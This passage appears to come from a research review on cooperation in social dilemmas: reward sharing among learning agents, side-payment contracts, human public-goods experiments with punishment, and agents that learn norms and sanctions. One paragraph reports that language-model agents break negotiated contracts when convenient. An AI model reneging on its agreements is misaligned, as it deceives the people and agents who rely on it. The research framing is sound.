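| Prisoner's Dilemma (usual numbers) | 2 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives 3 | 2 | 3/4 |
| The same, with the 3 split between two co-players | 3 | 3/5 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 |

The last two rows are for versions of Harvest and Cleanup. In Commons Harvest, the group's average collection rose abruptly from 295 apples when agents kept 0.33 of their reward to 540 when they kept 0.29. In a recorded Clean Up group, one agent learned to clean full-time, harvesting nothing and getting its reward from its share of the others' apples.

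An agent in Commons Harvest that gives away about 70% of its rewards gives each of its six co-players only about 12%, so it still values its own apple 2.5 times as much as a co-player's. The estimates come from five training runs per game. They are conservative because they measure how much agents must give away to overcome selfish habits. Agents that had never met a co-player learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their rewards, though they took longer.

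In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards brought no improvement, and the game turned out not to be a dilemma. Eating the mushrooms that benefited everyone made more of them grow, which increased even a selfish agent's reward in the long run. Agents trained in the full group from the start failed to discover this because the benefit came much later. Poor results from independent learners therefore don't prove that their interests conflict.

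### Would self-interested agents sign?

Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma gain from exchanging shares, since each gets −1 with the deal and −2 without it. A one-sided deal, in which only player A gives up a share, is less attractive. Player B bears the full cost of cooperating and receives only a fraction of what A gains, so A has to give away half of its reward before B will cooperate. A still does better by defecting, which leaves A with a reward of zero and nothing to share. B ends up with −3 and would do better to refuse the deal. If all payoffs were 3 higher, the same deal would leave each player with 1.5 instead of 1, and both could accept it. The threshold for cooperation is the same in both versions, but a share of a negative reward lowers the recipient's payoff.

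Jackson and Wilkie (2005) proved in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* that a group may not reach the best outcome even when every player can make any binding promise it likes. In their model, all players announce at the same time, before the game, what they will pay each other for every possible combination of actions. Everyone knows the payoffs, promises cost nothing to make, and a court enforces them.

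Their example is a public good for two people. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth another 3, while contributing costs 5:

| | Co-player contributes | Co-player does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Do not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promised the other slightly more than 2 for contributing, both would contribute and end up with 2. But player 1 can do better with a different pair of promises. It commits to paying player 2 a sum so large if player 1 contributes that player 1 would never choose to contribute. It also offers player 2 just over 1 for contributing. Player 2 accepts, since it would lose only 1 by contributing alone. Player 1 receives 4, pays just over 1 and keeps almost 3.

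Player 2 cannot prevent this by promising payments. If it promises to pay player 1 for contributing, it never owes the money, because player 1 does not contribute. If it promises to pay player 1 for *not* contributing, player 1 can return the money as part of a larger offer. Each player can therefore secure almost 3 whatever the other promises, but they have only 4 to divide if both contribute, so at least one will always prefer to undermine the efficient deal.

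The same move does not benefit a player in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. A player that commits to defecting and gives its co-player just over 1 in reward to cooperate ends up with slightly less than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. In general, the move benefits the player when greed (T − R) exceeds fear (P − S), because the player gains T − R by defecting but has to compensate its co-player for P − S. Greed and fear are both 1 in the usual matrix, but in the public goods game greed is 2 and fear is 1.

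Jackson and Wilkie also found that letting players promise side payments can turn a game with an efficient equilibrium into one with only inefficient equilibria. The prospects for efficiency are better with three or more players.

Later work changes how players make their promises. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that efficient outcomes are, in a certain sense, easier to sustain if two players take turns making offers. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) let players pledge only small amounts in each of many rounds, which continue only while everyone consents. They prove that, from almost any equilibrium, players can reach every outcome that maximizes total welfare and leaves each of them better off. This presumably works because a player that starts committing to defect reveals its plan while the pledges are still small,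 so the others can stop.

### Contracts that anyone can veto

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, avoid competing promises by letting only one agent propose. Their *formal contract* is a list of zero-sum transfers that depend on the state and on what everyone does, plus an optional payment on signing. The procedure is simple:

1. One agent proposes a contract.
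2. Every other agent accepts or rejects it, and a single rejection is enough to cancel it.
3. If all accept, the agents play with the transfers added to their rewards. Otherwise, they play the original game.

An agent that signs a contract can still choose any action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract might require a defector to transfer 1.5 in reward to its co-player, which has the same effect as the players promising each other 1.5. Both players have a reason to sign because they would otherwise defect.

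Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* of the game with contracts maximizes the group's total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy from any point in the game, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.

In the proof, the other agents accept a contract only if they do at least as well as they would without one, so the proposer can earn at most the highest possible group total minus what the others would get without a contract. It reaches this limit by proposing transfers that deter any departure from the best joint policy. Because the proposer keeps everything left over, it earns the most when the total is as large as possible.

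The payoffs can be very unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best total payoff is −2, and the co-player would get −2 without a contract. The proposer can therefore offer a contract that fines defection and charges the co-player a signing fee of 1. Both players then cooperate, but the proposer gets 0 and the co-player still gets −2. Limits on transfers can make the result fairer but may reduce total welfare.

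The theorem also requires that agents observe the full state and can write contracts with very large transfers. It can fail if two agents can propose contracts. One of them might then act to improve its payoff from rejecting the other's contract, which is close to the problem Jackson and Wilkie identified.

In their experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the contracts themselves and left one number for the agents to settle. In Cleanup, that number was how much reward the other agents together transferred to an agent for each piece of waste it removed, up to 0.2. In Harvest, it was the fine for picking an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby, up to 10. They also built a traffic game in which cars approaching a merge hold up an ambulance. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1.

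The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs per setting. Standard reinforcement learning was enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes. It did less well in Harvest and Cleanup. Agents there had to learn how to behave under a contract while also learning which contract to choose, so an early misjudgement could lead them to settle on a poor one.

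To address this, the researchers trained the agents in two phases. For roughly the first nine tenths of training, the agents played under randomly chosen contracts and learned what each was worth to them. The researchers then froze this behaviour and trained the agents only to propose and accept contracts. In Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game, groups trained this way did at least as well as agents under a single controller that maximized total reward, except in Harvest with two agents, who had so much space that there was hardly a dilemma. In a simple public goods game with larger groups, standard training with contracts worked better.

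The veto was weaker in these experiments than in the theorem. To make contracts easier to explore, the second phase counted the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. With eight agents, a contract could therefore pass in training even if most of them would have voted against it.

### Who enforces the deal?

Christoffersen and colleagues' agents cannot break a contract, because its transfers go straight into the rewards they learn from. Schmid and colleagues' markets work the same way. The environment checks what each agent did and transfers the reward. Jackson and Wilkie assume a court that can observe every action. In all three cases, the agents may choose the terms, but they depend on an outside authority to enforce them, and they cannot deceive it or withhold a transfer.

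Willis and colleagues list some ways to enforce agreements between agents outside a simulation, including reputation, the law and smart contracts, which are programs that pay automatically when set conditions are met. Agents could also delegate the game to programs that inspect each other before they play. The agents also need a currency that they all value equally. Enforcing a contract over actions requires someone to specify and check the behaviour that triggers each payment, while enforcing an agreement to share rewards requires only a record of what each agent earned.

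*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that changing agents' rewards may not be feasible in practice. It instead has each agent propose a plan for its own actions and then decide whether to commit to it, without transferring any reward. Christoffersen and colleagues had already pointed out a problem with similar commitments in Cleanup, where no agent would bind itself to clean the river without compensation.

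Recent work has moved to agents built on language models, which can write their own contract terms. *CoopEval* (2026) includes contracts with zero-sum transfers among the mechanisms it tests in four social dilemmas. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate agreements written in formats ranging from ordinary language to executable code.

Language-model agents often break contracts when nothing forces them to comply. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), the agents negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple concession rule did. They left out provisions for different circumstances, although these were easy to express in ordinary language, and they broke their contracts when it was convenient. The paper concludes that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives, since both the agents and the people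 they represent could otherwise profit from defection.

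## What do people do when they can pay to reward or punish?

Contracts between artificial agents hold because the environment enforces them. In laboratory experiments, groups of people often sustain cooperation without that enforcement, because some members spend their own money to punish those who do not cooperate. Economists study this mostly with the *public goods game*, which works like a Prisoner's Dilemma with more players, each of whom chooses how much to cooperate.

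### One round of the game

Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide, at the same time, how many to put into a shared project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four. Each token in the project therefore pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who gave it. At the end, the players exchange their tokens for money.

The table shows what a player earns by giving everything or nothing:

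| | Other three give everything | Other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Give 20** | 32 | 8 |
| **Give 0** | 44 | 20 |

A player who gives a token loses 1 and gets back 0.4, so the giver loses 0.6 whatever the others do. A player who gives nothing therefore ends up with 12 more tokens than if they had given everything. But each token given also earns the other three players 1.2 in total, so the group gains 0.6. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one gives.

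Fehr and Gächter (2000) used these numbers in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, and many later experiments copied them. Without punishment, people typically start out fairly generous and then give less and less. In a survey of 12 such experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, average contributions began at 40% to 60% of the endowment, but by the final round 73% of the participants gave nothing.

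This decline in contributions resembles that of naive learners into mutual defection, but the cause may be different. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute it to *imperfect conditional cooperation*, meaning that many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give slightly less than the others. If everyone gave 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions would fall to 39% of their starting level by the tenth round, even if nobody became more selfish.

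### Adding punishment

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order. Some students stayed in the same group of four throughout. The rest joined a new, randomly drawn group every round.

In the rounds with punishment, players first saw what each member of their group had contributed. They could then assign up to ten points to each of the others, and each point took away 10% of what the recipient had earned in that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and the cost rose to 30 tokens for ten points. The instructions used neutral language and did not mention punishment.

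Suppose three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing. The three contributors then have 24 tokens each and the free-rider has 44. If each contributor assigns one point, the free-rider loses 30% and ends up with 30.8, slightly less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. The contributors are left with 23 each.

Punishment had a large effect on contributions. The table gives the averages out of 20 tokens:

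| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5% of the players gave everything in the final round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the final round without it. Players mostly punished those who gave too little. A player in a fixed group who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to remove about two thirds of that round's earnings.

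Contributions jumped as soon as the researchers introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) note that models of purely selfish learning have trouble explaining these jumps, because players in such models respond only to past experience. The players in the experiment seem to have expected punishment before experiencing any.

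Fehr and Gächter repeated the experiment in 2002 with a simpler form of punishment that has since become common, in which the punisher gives up 1 unit of money and the target loses 3. Contributions rose from round to round with punishment and fell without it, according to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*.

### Why would anyone pay to punish?

A contributor who leaves the punishing to others saves the cost and still benefits if the free-rider starts to contribute, which is called *second-order free-riding*. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) describes punishment as a public good itself, since everyone gains when free-riders change their behavior but nobody has an incentive to pay to punish them.

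If all players were self-interested and knew this about each other, punishment would make no difference. In the final round, punishing could not improve anyone's later earnings, so nobody would punish and nobody would contribute. Players would know this in the second-to-last round, so punishing would be pointless then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

In practice, a selfish player in a fixed group might profit from punishing. Fehr and Gächter found that when players in these groups gave less than the maximum and were punished, they contributed more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. An increase of that size earns every other member 1.84 tokens, so a punisher who spent 1 token on a single punishment point could recover it within a round, provided that point caused the increase.

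This explanation fails when groups change every round. In 78% of cases, punished players in these groups also contributed more afterwards, by 3.8 tokens on average, but the benefit almost always went to people who had not paid for the punishment. Players still punished free-riders, even in the last round. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which no two people met more than once, and found the same pattern.

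Fudenberg and Pathak (2008), in *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, removed the other possible motive for punishing, which is to teach the free-rider a lesson that benefits someone else. Their players could not observe punishment until the end of the session, so it could not change anyone's behavior during the game. They still paid to punish, which Fudenberg and Pathak take as support for the view that people enjoy punishing. The players also continued to cooperate, so the prospect of punishment seems to have been enough to sustain cooperation.

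Anger is the most likely immediate cause of punishment. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people who had not taken part in the experiment how they would feel about someone who contributed 2 while the other three contributed 14, 16 and 18. Their anger averaged 5.7 on a scale where 7 is the strongest, and 3.8 when the others had contributed only 3, 5 and 7. People who imagined being the free-rider expected even more anger from the others, averaging 6.3 and 4.2 in the same two cases. Anger therefore makes the threat of punishment credible, because potential free-riders expect others to punish them even at a loss. Questionnaire answers about imagined situations are weak evidence, but these fit the way people punished in the game.

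A reward-maximizing learner has no such motive to begin with, so it would have to find some other reason to punish.

### Can rewards do the same?

In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) tested rewards in some groups and sanctions in others. A reward was a zero-sum transfer, while a sanction cost both sides. People gave rewards at first but largely stopped, and contributions declined. Sanctions did more to keep contributions up.

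Rewards are harder to keep going, probably because players must keep paying them even when everyone contributes. In the four-player game above, a full contributor needs to receive 12 tokens more than a free-rider for contributing to be worthwhile. If everyone contributes and the rewards are transfers, each player has to hand out 12 tokens every round, say 4 to each of the others, and can save them all by quietly stopping. A threat of punishment costs nothing once everyone contributes, so players gain much less from second-order free-riding. LIO agents would face the same difference in cost.

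Rewards work much better when people can return them. In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), groups stayed together and players could recognize each other from round to round. A player could pay 4 units to give another player 12, or to take 12 away. Rewards sustained contributions as well as punishment did and led to higher earnings. In groups with both options, rewarding raised contributions and earnings, while punishing had no effect on contributions and reduced earnings.

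Part of the advantage comes from the reward rates. Two players who reward each other at these rates both gain 8 units per round, even if neither contributes to the project. The result shows that people can build a profitable exchange of favors around a public good, but they might not do so with zero-sum transfers, where mutual rewards cancel out.

### When punishment makes groups poorer

Higher contributions do not necessarily mean higher earnings. In the earlier example with one free-rider, punishment reduced the group's total from 116 tokens to 99.8, because the punishers spent 3 and the free-rider lost 13.2. The group recovers this loss only if contributions rise in later rounds.

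Fehr and Gächter's groups took several rounds to benefit from punishment. In the first round, players who could punish earned roughly 40% less than players who could not. Fixed groups with punishment came out ahead from the fourth round on, but groups that changed every round came out ahead only in the last two. By the final round, punishment raised earnings by about 20% in fixed groups and 10% in changing groups.

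Anonymity also protected the punishers from retaliation, since players never learned who had punished them. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

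Punishers do not always target free-riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-player game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and a punisher could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player. The researchers define *antisocial punishment* as punishing a player who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. It occurred in every city but was much more common in some. In some cities, people punished these players as harshly as those who gave less than the punisher.

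The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens in six of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment clearly or probably increased contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, with no significant change in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind, run in the United States and Western Europe, had always found an increase.

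People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Some of this correlation may come from how antisocial punishment is defined. No one can give less than a player who gives nothing, so any punishment by that player counts as antisocial, and cities with many such players will tend to have more of it. But antisocial punishment also seems to affect contributions. In cities where it was common, people punished for contributing little raised their contributions less. They had less reason to raise them, since contributing more did not protect them from punishment.

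Revenge explains at least part of this antisocial punishment. Across all cities, players who had received more punishment in one round gave more of it in the next, even after the researchers accounted for what both sides had contributed. Players could not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it.

Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people are more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions may work best alongside effective law enforcement. But the pattern is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it is not strong evidence that better courts would make people punish more fairly.

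Dreber and colleagues (2008) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could cooperate, defect, or pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. The option to punish led to more cooperation but not to higher average earnings, and the players who earned the most tended to punish the least. This correlation could arise even if punishing had no effect on a player's earnings, because someone who happens to meet many defectors will earn less and also have more reasons to punish.

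### More time, or a choice of rules

If punishment is expensive mainly at the beginning, it should be more worthwhile in longer games. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) tested this by comparing games of 10 and 50 rounds. Punishment did not raise earnings over 10 rounds, but it did over 50. Once contributions were high, players rarely had to punish anyone, so punishment cost them almost nothing while contributions stayed high.

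This weakens arguments against punishment that rely on short games, but it does not address the results on retaliation or antisocial punishment, because a longer game also gives people more time to take revenge.

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let players choose between two sets of rules, which none of the experiments above did. At the start of each of 30 rounds, every player joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group whose members could do neither. Players could see how people in both groups were doing.

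At first, only about a third of people joined the group that allowed sanctions. Contributions kept rising in that group and collapsed in the other. Players gradually moved to the sanctioning group, and by the end nearly everyone was in it and contributing almost everything.

Once the sanctioning group was earning more, even a selfish player had reason to join it. It is harder to explain why newcomers didn't overwhelm the group by enjoying its cooperation without helping to enforce it. One likely reason is that punishing costs very little when almost everyone contributes, so those who punish earn only slightly less than those who don't. The group may also have lost members who disliked its rules, since people could leave. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen in a population where many people punish high contributors, who would then have a good reason to return to the group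 without sanctions.

### Which conditions decide the outcome

Most of these experiments varied one or two things and kept the rest fixed, which makes it hard to tell how much each condition matters. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of the public goods game at once, with 7,100 people recruited online. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. The other features included whether players could chat, whether they could reward each other, what they could see, how much it cost to punish someone, and how much the punished player lost. For each combination, they compared games that allowed punishment with otherwise identical games that did not.

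The study had two waves. The first covered 320 conditions, usually with one game each, to find patterns across as many settings as possible. The second tested 20 new pairs of conditions, with 8 to 12 games per condition, to see whether the patterns held.

To compare such different games, the researchers measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation each group achieved:

normalized efficiency = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

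In the four-player game, the group earns 80 tokens if nobody contributes and 128 if everyone cooperates fully. On a scale where 80 tokens is 0 and 128 is 1, the group with one free-rider scores 0.75 before it punishes and 0.41 afterwards.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. But it lowered average efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63 and from 0.72 to 0.68, although the second drop could be due to chance. Punishment may have done so poorly partly because these groups cooperated well without it. Fehr and Gächter's players gave only 19% or 38% of their tokens when they could not punish, so they had far more to gain from it.

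The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, punishment reduced efficiency by 44% in the worst setting and increased it by 29% in the best. The best result in the first wave was an increase of 43%, but that figure comes from grouping similar games together and is less reliable.

The researchers then trained statistical models on the first wave to predict how well groups in the second wave would do with punishment, given the features of the game and how similar groups had done without it. The best model explained 53% of the variation. On average, the predictions of 53 academics explained 2% and those of 500 laypeople explained 5%, and none of them did better than the model.

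To find out which features the model depended on, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction error grew:

| Feature | Increase in error | Effect on groups with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Better |
| Tokens start in the project, and players withdraw them | 18% | Better if players can give any amount, worse if they must give all or nothing |
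| More rounds | 11.5% | Better only if players can chat |
| Players can also reward | 4.6% | Better |
| Higher return on each token | Very small | Better |
| More damage per token spent on punishing | Close to zero | No clear effect |

Communication mattered more than three times as much as any other feature. It may let people agree on what to contribute and whom to punish, so that they avoid arbitrary punishment and don't all punish the same person. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) similarly found that, in games where earlier rounds affect later ones, groups that succeeded with punishment seemed to share an understanding of when and how to use it from the start. Their initial contributions did not predict how well they would do.

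Showing players each other's earnings weakened the benefit of longer games with chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: people may become discouraged when they see free-riders or non-punishers earning more, and punishers may fear retaliation when others can identify them. The study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

The most surprising result is that the strength of punishment, which earlier researchers had studied in detail, hardly helped the model. This may mean that the social setting matters more than the size of the fine. Alsobay and colleagues also consider that the model may simply have picked up accidental patterns about punishment strength in the first wave. They had registered the second wave's conditions and the forecasting contest in advance, but not the analysis of individual features.

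The finding that more rounds help only when players can chat describes a tendency across many different games, none longer than 30 rounds. It does not rule out that silent groups can also learn to punish well in a particular game, especially a longer one. Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, for example, could not talk, yet by the fourth round they were earning more with punishment than without it.

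## Do learning agents learn to punish?

A reward-maximizing agent has no anger to motivate it, so it has to learn that punishing is worthwhile. This is difficult because the agent loses reward as soon as it punishes and gains only if the target later learns to behave better.

### A race between two learners

Suppose the players in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma see each other's move and can then give up 1 point to take 3 from a defector, as in many experiments with people. If an agent punishes defection with probability s, its co-player loses an extra 3s points on average by defecting. The constant −1 in the co-player's update becomes 3s − 1, so the co-player learns to cooperate as long as s is above one third.

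If the co-player cooperates with probability q, punishing lowers the punisher's reward by (1 − q)s per round on average, without any gain in that round. Each of the punisher's updates therefore lowers s, and s falls fastest when the co-player defects most.

The outcome depends on whether agents learn to cooperate before they stop punishing. For example, two identical agents might adjust their probabilities of cooperating and of punishing a defection directly, at the same rate, by following exact gradients. If they start by cooperating half the time and punishing half of all defections, cooperation rises to about 59%, then collapses once the probability of punishment has dropped to a third. To reach full cooperation, they would have to start by punishing more than about 62% of defections. Even then, agents that keep exploring will occasionally defect, and each defection gives the other agent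 another reason to stop punishing.

Perolat and colleagues' agents learned to use the removal beam in Harvest because removing a competitor leaves more apples for the shooter within the same episode.

### Letting the punisher keep the fine

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) avoided the problem by giving the fine to the punisher. The method works like the action market with a negative price. An agent names an action and receives a fine from a co-player that takes that action in the same step. With two ordinary actions, each agent has six choices, such as "cooperate and penalize defection" or "defect and penalize nothing".

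Within a step, naming an action to penalize can only increase the punisher's reward, so agents have an immediate reason to use the penalty.

The researchers trained simple Q-learners, which store a value for each action in a table, on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. They ran each game 100 times, with 4,000 steps per run. Without penalties, the agents did almost perfectly in Stag Hunt and less well in Chicken, and in some runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma both agents ended up defecting. With a fine of 2, the agents came close to the best result in Chicken and reached full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma after about 500 steps.

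They then tested a public goods game with 32, 64 and 128 agents, in which all contributions are doubled and divided equally among the group. Agents met in random pairs at each step and could penalize only their current partner, so each agent's number of choices stayed at six. Cooperation exceeded 90% at all three group sizes, and larger fines worked better.

But as in the action market, agents can also profit by fining cooperators. In the 64-agent game with a fine of 160, about 50 agents learned to cooperate and penalize defection. Another ten or so cooperated but penalized cooperation, and about four defected and penalized cooperation. Since nearly everyone cooperated, agents that penalized cooperation collected a fine from almost every partner they met, while those that penalized defection rarely collected anything. This is not visible in the group's total reward, because fines only transfer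 reward between agents.

It also means cooperation isn't a stable equilibrium here. Fining cooperators gives them a reason to defect, which makes it profitable to fine defectors again. Schmid and colleagues found such cycles when they analysed the Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties. They suggest that the agents settled on cooperation because they explored less as training went on.

They tested no version in which punishing costs the punisher anything. They left that cost out on purpose, to avoid second-order free-riding.

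### Learning what the group punishes

Rewarding an agent for punishing others doesn't teach it whom to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn this from each other. Their method, the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), assumes that every agent can observe all sanctions in the group, but not the other agents' rewards or policies. They compare this to driving, where people can hear each other's horns without knowing what each journey is worth.

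Agents sanction each other with a zapping beam. When one agent has another in range, zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. A shared record stores what the agent saw and whether it zapped. Each agent trains its own classifier, a separate neural network, on this record to predict from an image whether the group would disapprove.

The agent then gets an internal reward, on top of its environment reward, that depends on whether its zaps agree with the classifier:

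- +α if it zaps when the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50% or more
- −β if it zaps when the classifier puts the chance below 50%
- 0 if it does not zap

In the main experiments, β was twice α. An agent can therefore earn extra reward by punishing what the group punishes, and it also learns to avoid being punished.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in two games where agents have to agree on how to cooperate as well as do the work. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Berries grow faster the more there are of their colour, so the group does best with a single colour. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries, and the other half from green. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if the agents clean one kind more than the other.

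In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it last did and turns grey when it eats, so free-riders are easy to spot. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards deducts 10 from the target's reward and removes it for another 25 steps. The shooter loses only the time it spends zapping.

CNM agents earned more in both games than the same learners without a classifier or internal reward, even after counting the penalties they received. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour covered more than half of the patches on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in that game and rose in Cleanup, so less punishment doesn't explain the improvement. Instead, the agents changed whom they zapped. In Allelopathic Harvest, they became more likely to zap free-riders and agents that planted the wrong colour.

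The colour that the group settled on varied between the 20 runs, because CNM amplifies whatever pattern of sanctions appears while the agents are still acting mostly at random. In some runs, the group settled on blue, although every agent would have been better off with red or green. Once a group punishes agents for planting any other colour, no agent can easily change the outcome alone. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the method might select only harmful or unfair norms in some games.

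The researchers also had to freeze the classifiers early in training. When the classifiers kept learning in Cleanup, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that the classifiers lost the ability to classify behaviour that had disappeared, much as the LIO harvester stopped distinguishing successful cleaning from misses. Another is that agents were still zapping cooperators by accident, and the classifiers learned to recommend it. Classifiers trained only on sanctions their own agent observed still helped, but less than those trained on the full public record.

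An internal reward can also distract agents from the game. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, ran CNM in the Coin game. Both agents ended up punishing every action to collect internal reward, and never learned to collect coins. A two-player game is an unfavourable test for a method based on group norms, but nothing about the internal reward prevents the same result in a larger group.

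### The harmless taboo

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to enforce and obey norms that are fixed in advance. In each 1,000-step episode, eight agents from a population of 12 collected berries worth a reward of 4 each. One colour of berry was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate one, and from then on every berry that agent ate was worth only 1.

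Agents could fire a punishing beam that cost the shooter 20 and the target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- With *no rules*, punishing always cost the shooter 20.
- With the *important rule*, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. Any agent that ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever punished it received 35, for a net gain of 15. The mark then disappeared.
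- With the *silly rule*, the same taboo applied, but eating one particular harmless berry also marked an agent.

Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. They ate many other berries before it took effect, which made it very hard to tell which one was responsible. The taboo helped because agents that broke it lost reward immediately instead of much later. Groups with the important rule spent less time poisoned and eventually earned more than groups without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

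During the middle of training, groups with both the important rule and the silly rule earned more than groups with only the important rule. The silly rule should have been wasteful, because each punishment of a marked agent lowers the group's total reward by 20. With 15 populations in each condition, the difference in earnings was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth tenths of training, and it remained significant in the fourth and fifth after correction for multiple comparisons.

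Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. To punish, an agent must recognize a marked agent, approach it and aim, whichever taboo the target broke. A second taboo gives agents more violations to practise on, so they learn to punish more reliably, which makes it easier for others to learn what to avoid. Consistent with this explanation, punishments of marked agents first rose, then fell as agents ate fewer taboo berries. Agents with two taboos eventually ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

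The researchers also took agents out of training and placed each one in a room with only a berry or a marked agent. Those that had trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more readily early in training were much less likely to approach the poison later (a correlation of −0.86). The correlation was weaker with the silly rule (−0.46) and could be due to chance.

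*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the work, varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The silly rule tended to help more with larger groups and harder learning problems, although the pattern was uneven. Some populations with only the important rule relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, while those with both rules did not.

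The game is not a social dilemma, however, because berries were plentiful and avoiding the poison was in each agent's own interest. The taboo helped agents learn something they had failed to learn for themselves, rather than getting them to give something up for the group.

### Where the motive comes from

The three studies all give agents a reason to punish:

| Study | What punishing costs | What the punisher receives | What determines whom to punish |
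|---|---|---|---|
| Schmid and colleagues | Nothing | The target's fine | Each agent's own learning |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Time | Internal reward for agreeing with the group | The group's earlier sanctions |
| Köster and colleagues | 20, plus time | 35 if the target is marked | The designer's taboos |

Agents in these settings have no incentive for second-order free-riding, because an agent that leaves the punishing to others gives up a reward. In the taboo experiment, agents even have a reason to compete to punish, since only the one that removes the mark gets the reward. The results therefore show how well agents learn to punish when it benefits them, and how others respond, but they do not explain how agents would come to punish when doing so lowers their own reward.

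A built-in motive to punish is easier to defend in a model of people. Vinitsky and colleagues base their internal reward on evidence that people want to punish what their group disapproves of, and Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment with hidden punishment also supports this. But software agents that different companies train for their own purposes would have such a motive only if their designers chose to include it.

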